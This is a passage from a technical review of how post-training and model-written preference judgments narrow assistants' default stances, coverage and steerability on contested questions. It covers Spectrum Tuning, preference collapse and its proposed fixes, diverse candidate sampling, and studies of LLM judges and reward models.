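The councillor's ten opinions avoid the problem of labels because they show what one person thinks. But using them requires a skill that post-training appears to weaken, which *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls in-context steerability. The paper distinguishes this from the more familiar use of examples to show a model what task to do. A model given three English sentences with French translations can already translate into French and only has to recognise that the user wants a translation. The councillor's opinions, by contrast, give the model information it didn't have, and it must change its predictions to fit them.

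The researchers compared base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with the assistants their developers built from them. They used tasks from Spectrum Suite, a new collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In one task, a model sees up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicts the next. Others involve people's judgments of chatbot answers, or numbers drawn from an unknown distribution. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tried three prompt formats for each assistant and kept the best result.

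In 76 comparisons of accuracy, the assistants did significantly worse than their base models in 35, significantly better in 7, and not significantly differently in 33. The published counts don't account for the remaining comparison. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what assistants are trained on. But on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, the assistants were significantly better in 8 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in only 2. So the assistants could still learn from examples when the examples just showed them what to do.

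The drop in accuracy was often small. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% for the base model to 40.4% for the assistant. Overconfidence was a much bigger problem. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability fell from about 22% to less than 2%. When the assistant was wrong, it had usually given the person's real answer a probability close to zero.

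Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models such strong initial expectations that a few examples can't overcome them. Suppose libertarians give a certain kind of answer 80% of the time and other people give it 20% of the time. Each such answer multiplies the odds that the councillor is a libertarian by four, so three multiply the odds by 64. A model that starts with a probability of 50% should then reach about 98%, while one that starts at 1% should reach only 39%. If the councillor is a libertarian, the second model still gets this wrong despite using the evidence correctly, because its starting probability was too low.

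If this is what happens, a narrow default can directly damage a model's ability to learn from examples while barely affecting its ability to follow plain instructions. An instruction to argue as a libertarian names the outlook, so the model doesn't have to work it out. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they also thought the assistants might have had too much training on questions with one right answer.

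Spectrum Tuning also tests whether models can match how often people in a whole population give each answer, using a description and a question but no examples. On the international survey questions that Durmus and colleagues collected, Gemma's Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's answers rose from 0.094 for the base model to 0.270 for the assistant (Jensen-Shannon distances of 0.31 and 0.52). Across the three model families and seven datasets, the divergence increased in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on an artificial task about random draws, which didn't involve people's opinions.

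Base models often fail to give valid answers, a practical disadvantage that these figures don't show. In this test, they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled it before measuring the match. In separate tasks that gave a description but no examples, fewer than 20% of the base models' responses were valid, compared with more than 70% of the assistants'. A base model may therefore predict the councillor's views more accurately, but an assistant is a better choice for the student who needs a debate speech.

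These comparisons show a loss that model-written feedback might contribute to, but they don't isolate its effect, because the developers' assistants differ from their base models in every part of post-training.

### Training a model to adapt

The same researchers designed a form of post-training, also called Spectrum Tuning, to make base models easier to use without this loss. It works as follows:

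1. Choose a task with many possible answers, such as predicting one person's survey responses, and write a short description of it.
2. After the description, list the person's questions and answers in random order. Leave out the description one time in five.
3. Have the model predict each answer from everything that comes before it. Calculate the loss on the answers only, and skip the first answer if there is no description to go on.
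4. Adjust the model to give the real answers higher probabilities, and move on to the next task. Stop after one pass through the data.

When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, which doesn't identify the person, so it does best by spreading its probability over the possible answers in realistic proportions. For later answers, it does best by using the earlier ones to narrow the possibilities. Random ordering trains it to ignore the order, and stopping after one pass makes it less likely to memorise particular answers.

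Models trained with the loss calculated only on the first answer produced fewer distinct valid responses in later tests with examples. Using only the last answer instead raised the average divergence from the target distributions from 0.069 to 0.103.

On tasks from sources that weren't in the training data, the new models were usually about as steerable as the base models. Their accuracy was similar in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2, and their loss was lower in 14. They matched target distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. More than 90% of their probability went to valid answers. They also gave much more varied answers than the assistants. In 100 attempts at a task with many correct responses, the Gemma version averaged 40.5 different valid ones, compared with 6.2 for Google's assistant. Asking an assistant for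 several answers at once can reduce this difference.

An additional experiment suggests that ordinary post-training doesn't destroy the underlying knowledge. The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the finished assistants instead of the base models. The assistants' average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models that started from a base model. The test data came from separate sources, so the assistants probably hadn't just learned the answers during the extra training. It seems they still had most of the necessary information but no longer used it by default.

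Models trained this way were generally worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability, and often failed to follow specific requirements such as answering in five words. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tests also mostly measured short answers and predictions, so they don't show whether a Spectrum-Tuned model would write the student a better speech. And because the method trains models directly on recorded answers, with no judge choosing between candidates, it doesn't address whose feedback is better.

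Another approach is to turn the examples into a description that doesn't rely on group labels. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) inferred written "value profiles" from people's past judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those judgments that was useful for predicting new ones. Grouping people by profile also predicted their judgments far better than using the same number of demographic groups. The councillor's profile might mention a strong dislike of fines and a belief in civic duty, which is more informative about their view of compulsory voting than the label "conservative". The councillor could also read and correct the profile.

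## How does training on a model's judgments change each kind of diversity?

Most assistants, unlike models trained with Spectrum Tuning, learn from a judge's choices between answers. Training uses those choices in the same way whether the judge is a crowd of people or a model, so researchers can change only the judge and see which kinds of diversity decrease. For a small example, readers can work out the result by hand.

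### One round of training

Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first. If judges prefer A to B with probability p, the best-fitting reward model has

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Developers then train the assistant to maximise average reward minus the beta-weighted penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known exact solution to this problem. For each answer y,

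new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. With only two answers, Z cancels out and leaves

new odds of A = old odds of A × (judge's odds of A)^(1/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. When beta is 1, the judge's evidence counts once. It counts twice when beta is 0.5 and ten times when beta is 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, so two developers' values of beta are comparable only if their scores are on the same scale.

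### Default stances

Suppose an assistant argues for compulsory voting (A) in 60% of its answers and against it (B) in 40%, and beta is 0.5. The old odds of A are 1.5. Judges who also split 60–40 have odds of 1.5, and squaring them gives 2.25. The new odds are 1.5 × 2.25 = 3.375, so the assistant now argues for A about 77% of the time. Training moved the assistant by about 17 percentage points, even though the judges had the same lean, because it added their lean to the assistant's own.

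If a model that picks A nine times in ten replaces the crowd, its odds of 9 become 81 when squared. Multiplying the assistant's starting odds of 1.5 by 81 gives new odds of 121.5, or about 99% for A. The entropy of the assistant's answers falls from 0.97 bits to 0.78 with the crowd and to 0.07 with the model. If the public splits 60–40 in favor of A, the total variation distance between the assistant and the public grows from 0 to 0.17 with the crowd and to 0.39 with the model.

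The result also depends on which view the judge favors. If a model judge picked B nine times in ten, A would appear in less than 2% of answers. A judge with no preference would leave the assistant at 60% whatever the value of beta.

A beta of 0.5 is higher than is normal in real training. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. In the paper's example, the starting model has no lean and the population splits 80–20. With beta at 0.1, the majority's answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. In the voting example, a beta of 0.1 would let the 60–40 crowd move the assistant to 98.9%. At 0.01, even a 52–48 crowd would move it above 99.9%.

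With a small enough beta, human labels narrow an assistant's defaults almost as much as a model's labels do. This is consistent with the narrowing in Llama 2, which probably learned from human preferences. The source of the labels affects defaults most when beta is fairly large, or when people and the model judge favour different sides.

### Why one model's labels vary less than a crowd's

The nine-in-ten judge could have the same underlying lean as the 60–40 crowd. A crowd's labels vary mainly because its members disagree. If 60% of people always favour compulsory voting and the rest always oppose it, a label from a randomly chosen person favours it 60% of the time. A model that rates the case for compulsory voting slightly stronger will probably reach the same conclusion nearly every time, much as a single voter would. Its labels vary only through randomness in its sampling and changes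 in the prompt.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *AlpacaFarm*, while building a cheap simulation of human feedback. They compared single labels with the majority of three others from the same source. The single label differed from the majority 35% of the time for people, but only 10% of the time for GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. That is roughly the rate expected from a judge that gives its usual answer nine times in ten. GPT-4 still agreed with the majority of human judges 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). A developer who checks only how well a model agrees with people could therefore miss the loss of variety.

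Dubois and colleagues imitated a crowd by combining 13 simulated judges, made from several models and prompts. This raised the error to 0.26, and randomly flipping a quarter of the labels as well raised it to 0.43. Flipping a quarter of the nine-in-ten judge's labels would reduce its preference for A to 70%, and the assistant would end at 89% instead of 99%. That slows the narrowing and restores the amount of disagreement, but the flips don't reflect anyone's opinion and are as common on questions with one right answer as on questions that divide people.

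A developer could also record softer labels. Constitutional AI limited the feedback model's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which would turn a preference of 90% into one of 60%. In the voting example, this would give 77%, the same result as the crowd. The limit has a similar weakness, since it would also record 60% if 95% of people agreed.

Consistent labels often produce better answers. Dubois and colleagues trained the same small model on labels from different sources, then had people compare its answers with those of an OpenAI model. People preferred the small model's answers 44% of the time before preference training, 43% after training on the noisy simulated crowd, 50% after training on the single GPT-4 judge, and 55% after training on human labels. The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the label source, but it measured how much people liked the answers, not how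 varied they were. The simulated crowd's labels varied most and gave the worst result, but human labels gave the best result despite varying far more than GPT-4's, so human labels aren't all noise. However, the people who rated the final answers may have shared tastes with the people who labelled the training data.

Other research supports treating some of the variation as information. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work that found structure in labellers' disagreements, and considers whether a person's own labels also shift systematically with their state while working. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of chatbot responses on gender-related topics from 1,095 Americans and Germans. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases. Models trained on all the ratings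 reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on the majority's rating. This result counts against the assumption that a majority vote only removes errors, though part of the benefit may have come from having more ratings to train on. Less toxic answers also aren't necessarily more varied.

### Preference collapse and its corrections

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which an assistant virtually disregards minority preferences. Collapse is certain if training includes no penalty. If 51% of judges prefer A, A has the higher score, so the assistant maximizes its score by giving A every time.

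With the penalty, training reproduces the judges' shares on every question only if beta is 1 and the starting model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real language model does. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, the starting model very often gave one response an almost infinitely higher probability than the other. The reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word lowers a text's probability.

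Those extreme ratios may not mean that the model has lost opinions. People can argue for compulsory voting in countless texts, and that view's share of the model's output is the sum of those texts' probabilities. A text for one view can therefore be a million times likelier than a text for another, even when the two views are equally common. Xiao and colleagues describe a real bias, but their comparison of single texts probably makes it look larger than it would be for whole views.

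Researchers disagree about how to describe the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting that goal. The second description seems clearer, since removing the penalty makes the collapse worse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that diversity keeps declining without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Under either description, the usual penalty doesn't train the model to match the judges' shares.

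Xiao and colleagues' correction, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for spread-out answers. With exactly the right bonus, the assistant's shares equal the judges' shares and the starting model has no influence. This caused a problem in practice because the starting model keeps the text readable, and one small model trained this way wrote text that barely resembled language. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to responses that were already fairly likely under the starting model. This brought two models' preferences 29% and 41% closer to those of their reward models than standard training did. Those figures are for a beta of 1; at a beta of 0.1, the improvement for the larger model was about 13%.

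Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into its two parts. One part rewards variety, and the other rewards answers that the starting model considers likely. In Soft Preference Learning, each part has its own weight, alpha for variety and beta for the starting model:

new odds of A = (old odds of A)^(β/α) × (judge's odds of A)^(1/α)

When alpha equals beta, this is the standard formula. When alpha is 1 and beta is small, it comes close to the judges' shares.

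A third method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is designed for cases where the judge always prefers the same answer. If a judge always picks A, then p is 1 and the fitted score gap is infinite, so the penalty can't restrain the assistant at any beta. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes how DPO can overfit such labels and ignore the penalty, which is an obvious risk with a very consistent model judge. IPO, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, rewards an answer for its probability of winning instead of the logarithm of its odds. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the gap stays finite. With beta at 0.5, if the assistant starts out giving A 60% of the time, a judge that always picks A would raise that to 80% under IPO and 100% under the standard method.

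GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, propose another change, which they call MARA. It sets a quality threshold and adjusts the reward of each answer above it to cancel the starting model's lean. All good answers then become equally likely. The table applies each rule to the same assistant, which starts at 60% for A:

| Training rule | Share of A with judges who split 60–40 | Share of A with a judge that picks A 90% of the time |
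|---|---|---|
| Standard, beta 1 | 69% | 93% |
| Standard, beta 0.5 | 77% | 99% |
| Standard, beta 0.1 | 98.9% | almost 100% |
| IPO, beta 0.1 | 80% | 98.8% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 90% |
| Soft Preference Learning, alpha 1, beta 0.1 | 61% | 90% |
| MARA, if both answers pass the threshold | 50% | 50% |

Preference matching and Soft Preference Learning stop training from exaggerating the judge's lean, but they still reproduce it. If the public splits 60–40 and the judge prefers the majority answer nine times in ten, an assistant that copies the judge differs from the public by 30 points. MARA ignores the judge's lean once both answers pass its reward threshold, which helps when the judge is biased but hurts when 95% of the public agrees. None of these methods can recover public opinion if the judge's labels contain no information about it.

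Reproducing disagreement isn't always desirable either. Xiao and colleagues want it only for questions without a single correct answer. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. This may be one reason the researchers got the best results from a compromise between standard training and full proportionality. Even a mild version lowered single-attempt accuracy on easy school maths problems from 34% to 24%. But when the model had 128 attempts at each of the hard problems, the share it solved at least once rose from 49% to 58%.

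They also tested the method on political opinions, collecting 32 responses to each of 60 Political Compass statements. Soft Preference Learning gave a wider spread of default stances than DPO. Making DPO's sampling more random gave a similar spread, but many of those answers turned into gibberish. The researchers didn't compare the stances with any population's opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that distributional pluralism improved.

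### Coverage

The same formula can improve coverage. Suppose an assistant argues for A in 54% of its answers, argues for B in 36%, and sets out both sides in 10%. The judge model prefers a both-sides answer to a one-sided one four times out of five, which is odds of 4 to 1, and has no preference between A and B. With beta at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of both-sides answers by 4² = 16. The weights become 54, 36 and 160, so both-sides answers rise from 10% to 64%, while A falls to about 22% and B to about 14%.

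The average answer now contains 82% of the two views, up from 55%. Entropy falls from 1.34 bits to 1.29, so the answers have also become slightly more alike. At a beta of 0.1, nearly every answer would set out both sides, so coverage would be nearly complete and the default would hardly vary. Lake and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2. A test of distributional pluralism that compared whole answers with a public split 60–40 would show a large loss, as it did for the survey model.

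The result would reverse if the judge instead preferred decisive answers to both-sides answers four to one. The both-sides share would fall from 10% to 0.7%, and the remaining answers would split almost exactly 60–40, so the assistant would match the public nearly perfectly but have almost no coverage. A preference for short answers could have the same effect, since covering more views usually takes more words.

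Long answers aren't necessarily broad, though. Dubois and colleagues found that both people and simulated judges preferred longer answers. When they picked the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the average length rose from 278 characters to 570. In one example, the model was asked for the five most common causes of stress. It listed five both before and after preference training, but afterwards it added a sentence or so about each.

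A crowd might also judge both-sides answers differently than a model would. Imagine 60 supporters and 40 opponents of compulsory voting, each of whom likes their own side's case best, a both-sides answer second and the other side's case least. The supporters prefer A to the both-sides answer, so the both-sides answer loses that comparison 60–40, but it beats B by the same margin. No set of scores fits all the crowd's choices exactly, but if every pair is equally common in the data, the best fit puts the both-sides answer midway between A and B. One round at a beta of 0.5 then raises A from 54% to 75% and reduces both-sides answers from 10% to 8%. In this invented case, human feedback reduces coverage, while feedback from an even-handed model increases it. Real people may like balanced answers more than these partisans do.

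A preference for balance also does little for views that the judge doesn't reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that training doesn't change the relative probability of two answers with equal scores, whatever the value of beta. Suppose 5% of the assistant's both-sides answers mention voters whose religion forbids them to vote. If the judge scores answers the same with or without this point, the proportion is still 5% after training. If the judge treats the point as a slight distraction and prefers answers without it 55–45, then at a beta of 0.1 the proportion falls to 0.7%. The assistant would look much more balanced than before, but the rare view would appear in a smaller share of its both-sides answers.

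### Steerability

Steerability concerns requests such as "argue against compulsory voting". Suppose the assistant writes a faithful speech 70% of the time and a hedged one 30%. If the judge rewards fidelity and prefers the faithful speech four to one, a round of training at a beta of 0.5 raises the share of faithful speeches to 97%. The same training lowers that share to 13% if the judge rewards balance instead and prefers the hedged speech four to one.

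Both judges might give identical labels on ordinary questions about voting. The difference appears only when a judge must choose whether to reward an answer for doing what the user asked or for matching the judge's own stance. Instructions to the judge could help here, such as telling it to assess a requested speech by how well it makes the requested case.

The developer might not include any such prompts in the training data. In the formula, each prompt has its own set of answers and scores, so nothing changes for a prompt that has no comparisons. In real training, though, one reward model scores the answers to every prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a simple version, in which the reward model reduces each prompt and answer to a list of numerical features and adds them up with learned weights. If one feature measures how much an answer acknowledges the other side, comparisons on neutral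 questions could give it a positive weight. A hedged speech also has that feature, so it could get a higher score even if no judge has compared two speeches.

The harm depends on how much of the preference carries over. If none does, the share of faithful speeches stays at 70%. If half of the score gap from the coverage example carries over, the share falls to 37%, and if all of it does, to 13%. So a judge that greatly improves coverage might damage steerability even if it was never given a request for a one-sided speech. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues measured this effect. A reward model can learn to avoid it, because its features depend on the prompt as well as the answer, but only if the data contain both questions, where balance is good, and requests for debating speeches, where it is bad.

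Preference training made the Tulu 2 models follow persona instructions more often, which is a reason for some optimism. But the models' statements also became more alike, as the formula would predict whenever a faithful answer requires variety. Suppose an assistant speaks for a group that splits 70–30 and initially gives the two answers in those proportions. If judges prefer the majority's answer 70–30, one round of training at a beta of 0.5 raises that answer's share to 93%. The assistant still usually gives the group's most common opinion, but the minority's share has fallen to 7%.

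### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible result of unlimited training, but developers usually stop earlier, which leaves an assistant somewhere between the starting model and that result. With a beta of 0.1 and even mildly one-sided judges, the formula predicts almost no variety on contested questions. Sorensen and colleagues tested assistants on survey questions and found that their answers had become less varied than people's, but still varied. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but point out that the assistant is still moving towards a biased target.

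Training can also end up narrower than the formula predicts. The usual penalty applies mostly to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that it doesn't penalize a model for dropping answers that the starting model did give. In the voting example, an assistant that stops arguing for B incurs a penalty of only 0.05 when beta is 0.1, and with the 60–40 judges it gains 0.16 in average reward. Keeping B in about 1% of answers would be better, but by so little that real training could easily drop B anyway.

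*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar failure in simple models that choose each word from only the previous one. After training with a beta of 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs earned the reward, but their total variation distance from the theoretical target was 0.70. Such models could have got as close as 0.36. Large assistants are far more flexible, so the size of this gap may not carry over to them.

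Some researchers would change how the penalty measures distance. In tests on maths and coding, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the usual measure left a model with one style of solution, while a measure that penalises missing answers preserved several. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter more than the choice of measure. Xiao and colleagues show that other measures in the same broad family also fail to reproduce the judges' shares. These findings are compatible, because a different measure could preserve the case against compulsory voting but still give it the wrong share.

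The formula also assumes that training considers every possible answer, but a judge sees only a few candidates. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses IPO, in which an answer's reward depends on which other answers it competes against. In the standard method, the choice of candidates determines what the reward model can learn. An answer the starting model never gives stays at zero however much a judge would like it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implied rewards are also unreliable for answers the starting model gives very rarely. If only 0.1% of answers mention religious objections, a judge that strongly favours them could raise their share to 1.6% in one ideal round at a beta of 0.5. But if the assistant writes four candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, the judge will see such an answer only about four times.

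## What do model-written candidates and model judges do on contested questions?

A judge can reward a view only if one of the candidate answers expresses it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measures how often ordinary sets of candidates leave out values that many people want an answer to reflect. It uses everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing, rather than political questions, but even these can divide people. In a hypothetical example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want secular comfort.

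### Candidates that share the same values

The study uses two scales that summarise much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, including religious belief, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival, which emphasises economic and physical security, to self-expression, which emphasises personal autonomy. For each prompt, the researchers prepared an answer for each end of a scale and a balanced answer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 20 of the 60 prompts, each person chose a favourite from these three answers and an ordinary one by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

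Most people's choices averaged near the middle of both scales, but in every country a substantial number of people clearly preferred each combination of values. Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts in English. Nearly all their scores were secular-rational and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of people's scores.

The 41% includes everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales, even people more secular than any of the models. Chance also scatters people's scores more than the models', because each person saw only about 14 of the 42 relevant prompts, while each model answered all of them. The difference in spread is therefore partly noise, but noise can't explain why all 21 models ended up on the same side.

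The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, when prompted in French, Italian and Portuguese. When prompted in Hindi, some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values.

For training, the variety within one set of candidates matters more than a model's average, because the judge compares answers within a set. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four, the most that people usually compare. On average, only 15% of sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. If all prompts were alike, 15% would mean that about one answer in 25 was traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent samples for a 60% chance of getting one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since choosing less likely words doesn't necessarily change the values an answer expresses.

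The researchers got much better results by asking a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't mention religion, tradition or security, so the models could already write from these outlooks but left them out by default. Similarly, finished assistants had kept most of the information that Spectrum Tuning brought back.

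### What training learns from similar candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the missing answers affect training. They took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and diverse answers that the same Llama model wrote as a set. They told GPT-4o to pick whichever of two answers better fitted particular values, such as traditional ones, so the judge's own opinions would be unlikely to explain a failure to learn those values.

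The researchers tried four methods on two Llama assistants, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They showed the assistant ten prompts with the chosen answers, trained it on the chosen answers, trained it on the comparisons with DPO, or used reinforcement learning with the judge's comparisons as the reward. GPT-4o then compared the answers each method produced with those of the original assistant.

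None of the methods worked well with independently sampled candidates, even when the candidates came from 21 models. The assistants produced by the three training methods expressed the target value better than the originals only about half the time, close to chance. With diverse candidates, which came from one model asked for variety, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

The reason is probably that the candidates differ too little. A judge who wants traditional answers but sees two secular ones still has to choose, and the label may reflect only a small difference in wording. Thousands of such labels teach the assistant very little about tradition. If every answer is secular, the assistant also can't learn that a judge prefers secular answers. This would explain why diverse candidates helped even with secular-rational and self-expressive values, which were already common in the ordinary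 candidates.

Because the judge, the prompts and the training methods stayed the same, this experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the candidates. However, it compares several ways of generating candidates with models and includes none written by people. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect how GPT-4o classifies answers as traditional. In checks against 120 labels assigned by hand, its labels matched 85.8% of the time on the traditional scale and 78.3% on the survival scale.

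The experiment also doesn't measure distributional pluralism, since each assistant learned a single value rather than a population's mix of values. It does show that ordinary candidates can make a default stance very hard to change, even when the judge selects for a different one.

Asking for diversity only partly helps. Four in ten sets still had no traditional answer, and the model determines which values count as diverse. It may also stereotype a religious person's answer, as models did when they answered as unusual personas. If the only traditional candidate is a caricature, a religious judge might reasonably prefer a secular one.

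The researchers have since used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. Each conversation begins with three diverse answers and one ordinary answer from Llama. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so a developer can see how opinion divides instead of relying on one person's choice. Models still wrote all the candidates, but people chose among them. The experiments with GPT-4o as judge can't show how varied an assistant's defaults would be after training on these people's choices.

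### Neutral when answering, one-sided when judging

If the candidates do include both sides, the outcome depends on the judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to see whether models that answer controversial questions neutrally also judge answers to them neutrally. The questions had two defensible answers. One was whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and another was whether the DREAM Act, a proposal about young undocumented immigrants, is good for America. Where records of people's answers existed, the researchers mostly chose questions on which no more than 70% agreed.

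Each model first answered the questions with "agree", "disagree" or "debatable". It then judged pairs of short essays, one for each side, written by another copy of the model. A further copy checked that neither essay conceded to the other side. The judge could declare a tie, but every model chose this option much less often than it had answered "debatable".

When the models scored each essay separately from 0 to 10, they again took sides more often on controversial and subjective questions than when they answered those questions, but less often on ambiguous questions about language. Judges often gave two well-argued essays the same score whatever their conclusions. Under the one-round formula, equal scores leave an assistant's split between two views unchanged, so separate scoring may sometimes do less harm than pairwise comparison. Radharapu and colleagues didn't train any assistants on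 the judgments, so they couldn't test this.

Part of the contrast between answering and judging comes from the tasks themselves. A teacher who thinks compulsory voting is debatable can still say which of two students wrote the better essay. The study had no human judges, so it can't show how often people would declare a tie. The models' neutrality when answering also depended on the options offered. Without a neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side.

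Judges can take sides in individual comparisons without harming an assistant's default stance, provided each side wins about half the time. The reported examples suggest that the same side keeps winning instead. In moral dilemmas the judges tended to favour saving more lives, and on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended towards "no". On three kinds of question with records of human answers, the judges with the most one-sided verdicts were also the furthest from people's answers.

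In the study, models also debated each other before a judge decided. The rate of ties depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models had debated. Radharapu and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge brings its own stance to the debate. That may be true, but a steady rate of ties doesn't prove that the judge always picked the same side.

They also compare the three roles with the three kinds of pluralism, matching answering with Overton, debating with steerable, and judging with distributional. The comparison is loose, because a model that calls a question "debatable" hasn't set out any of the views on it, and a judge that takes one side of an evenly divided question doesn't match the population's split. The experiment is best understood as a test of default stances in different roles. A developer who has checked only that an assistant answers neutrally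 doesn't know what preference labels it would give as a judge.

### Whose opinions do reward models score highly?

Reward models are another kind of judge, and they have opinions of a sort even though they don't write anything. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven publicly available reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, paired with each possible answer. To turn the scores into a distribution of opinion, Yang used

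P(answer c) = e^r(c) / Σ e^r(c′)

where the sum covers all the answers to the question. Yang then compared the results with people's answers on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

On questions drawn from PRISM, the best reward model scored 0.93 for its match with the whole group of respondents and the worst scored 0.73. These figures partly reflect how each model scales its scores. Suppose one reward model gives four answers scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 10, 0, 0 and 0. The formula that converts scores into percentages assigns the first answer about 48% for the first model and 99.99% for the second. The second model therefore looks much more extreme, even though both rank the answers identically.

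On the poll questions, the seven reward models had similar rankings of which of 60 groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. By contrast, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 often gave the most common answer among liberals and moderates. These are different models, but the contrast is a reason to test a reward model's opinions directly instead of inferring them from an assistant's.

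Yang writes that training an assistant with any two reward models that give the same rankings will produce the same result. This is true if training only maximises the score, but with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

Yang also tried to steer the reward models toward the views of 180 groups. One method added a short description of a person, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and a third added a survey question with the person's answer. The effects were small, with sizes of 0.06 to 0.15, and Yang inconsistently describes them as both almost never significant and highly significant. Most reward models matched a group better without the added text.

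Adding a description to a reward model's prompt therefore seems a poor way to get labels from different points of view. A judge built to follow instructions may do better. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o which value to reward, it usually chose correctly. But recognising an answer that expresses a named value is easier than predicting what a group of people would prefer, because members of the group disagree.

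### Do models side with some groups of people over others?

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had three models label social media comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each task. They then compared the models' 75,223 labels with those of individual people whose gender, race and education they knew.

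People's demographics made little difference to whether a model agreed with them. The estimated chance of agreement was between 46% and 55% for every group. The direction of the differences also varied, with the models agreeing more with white people about offensiveness and politeness but less with them in one of the two toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed with one another was by far the best predictor of whether a model agreed with any of them, and the choice of model and prompt also mattered more than demographics. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups isn't a substantial concern when models label data.

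The result is evidence against the simple view that model judges side with one demographic group. It is still compatible with Yang's finding, because reward models can rank groups in much the same order even if the differences between groups are small. In Yang's study too, the choice of reward model affected how close the match was more than the choice of group did.

A model can agree equally with every group and still give labels that lack diversity. Suppose men and women both split 60–40 on whether a comment is offensive. A model that always gives the majority's label agrees with 60% of the men and 60% of the women, so it shows no gender bias, but its labels leave out the view of the other 40%. Brown and colleagues also didn't test political groups, and their tasks weren't about policy. Politics could affect a judge's view of compulsory voting much more than gender affects its view of a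 rude email.

### Different judges want different things

Developers might restore some variety by using several model judges if those judges had different preferences. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, studied 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of answers, mostly to general requests. The judges picked an overall winner for each pair and compared the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail.

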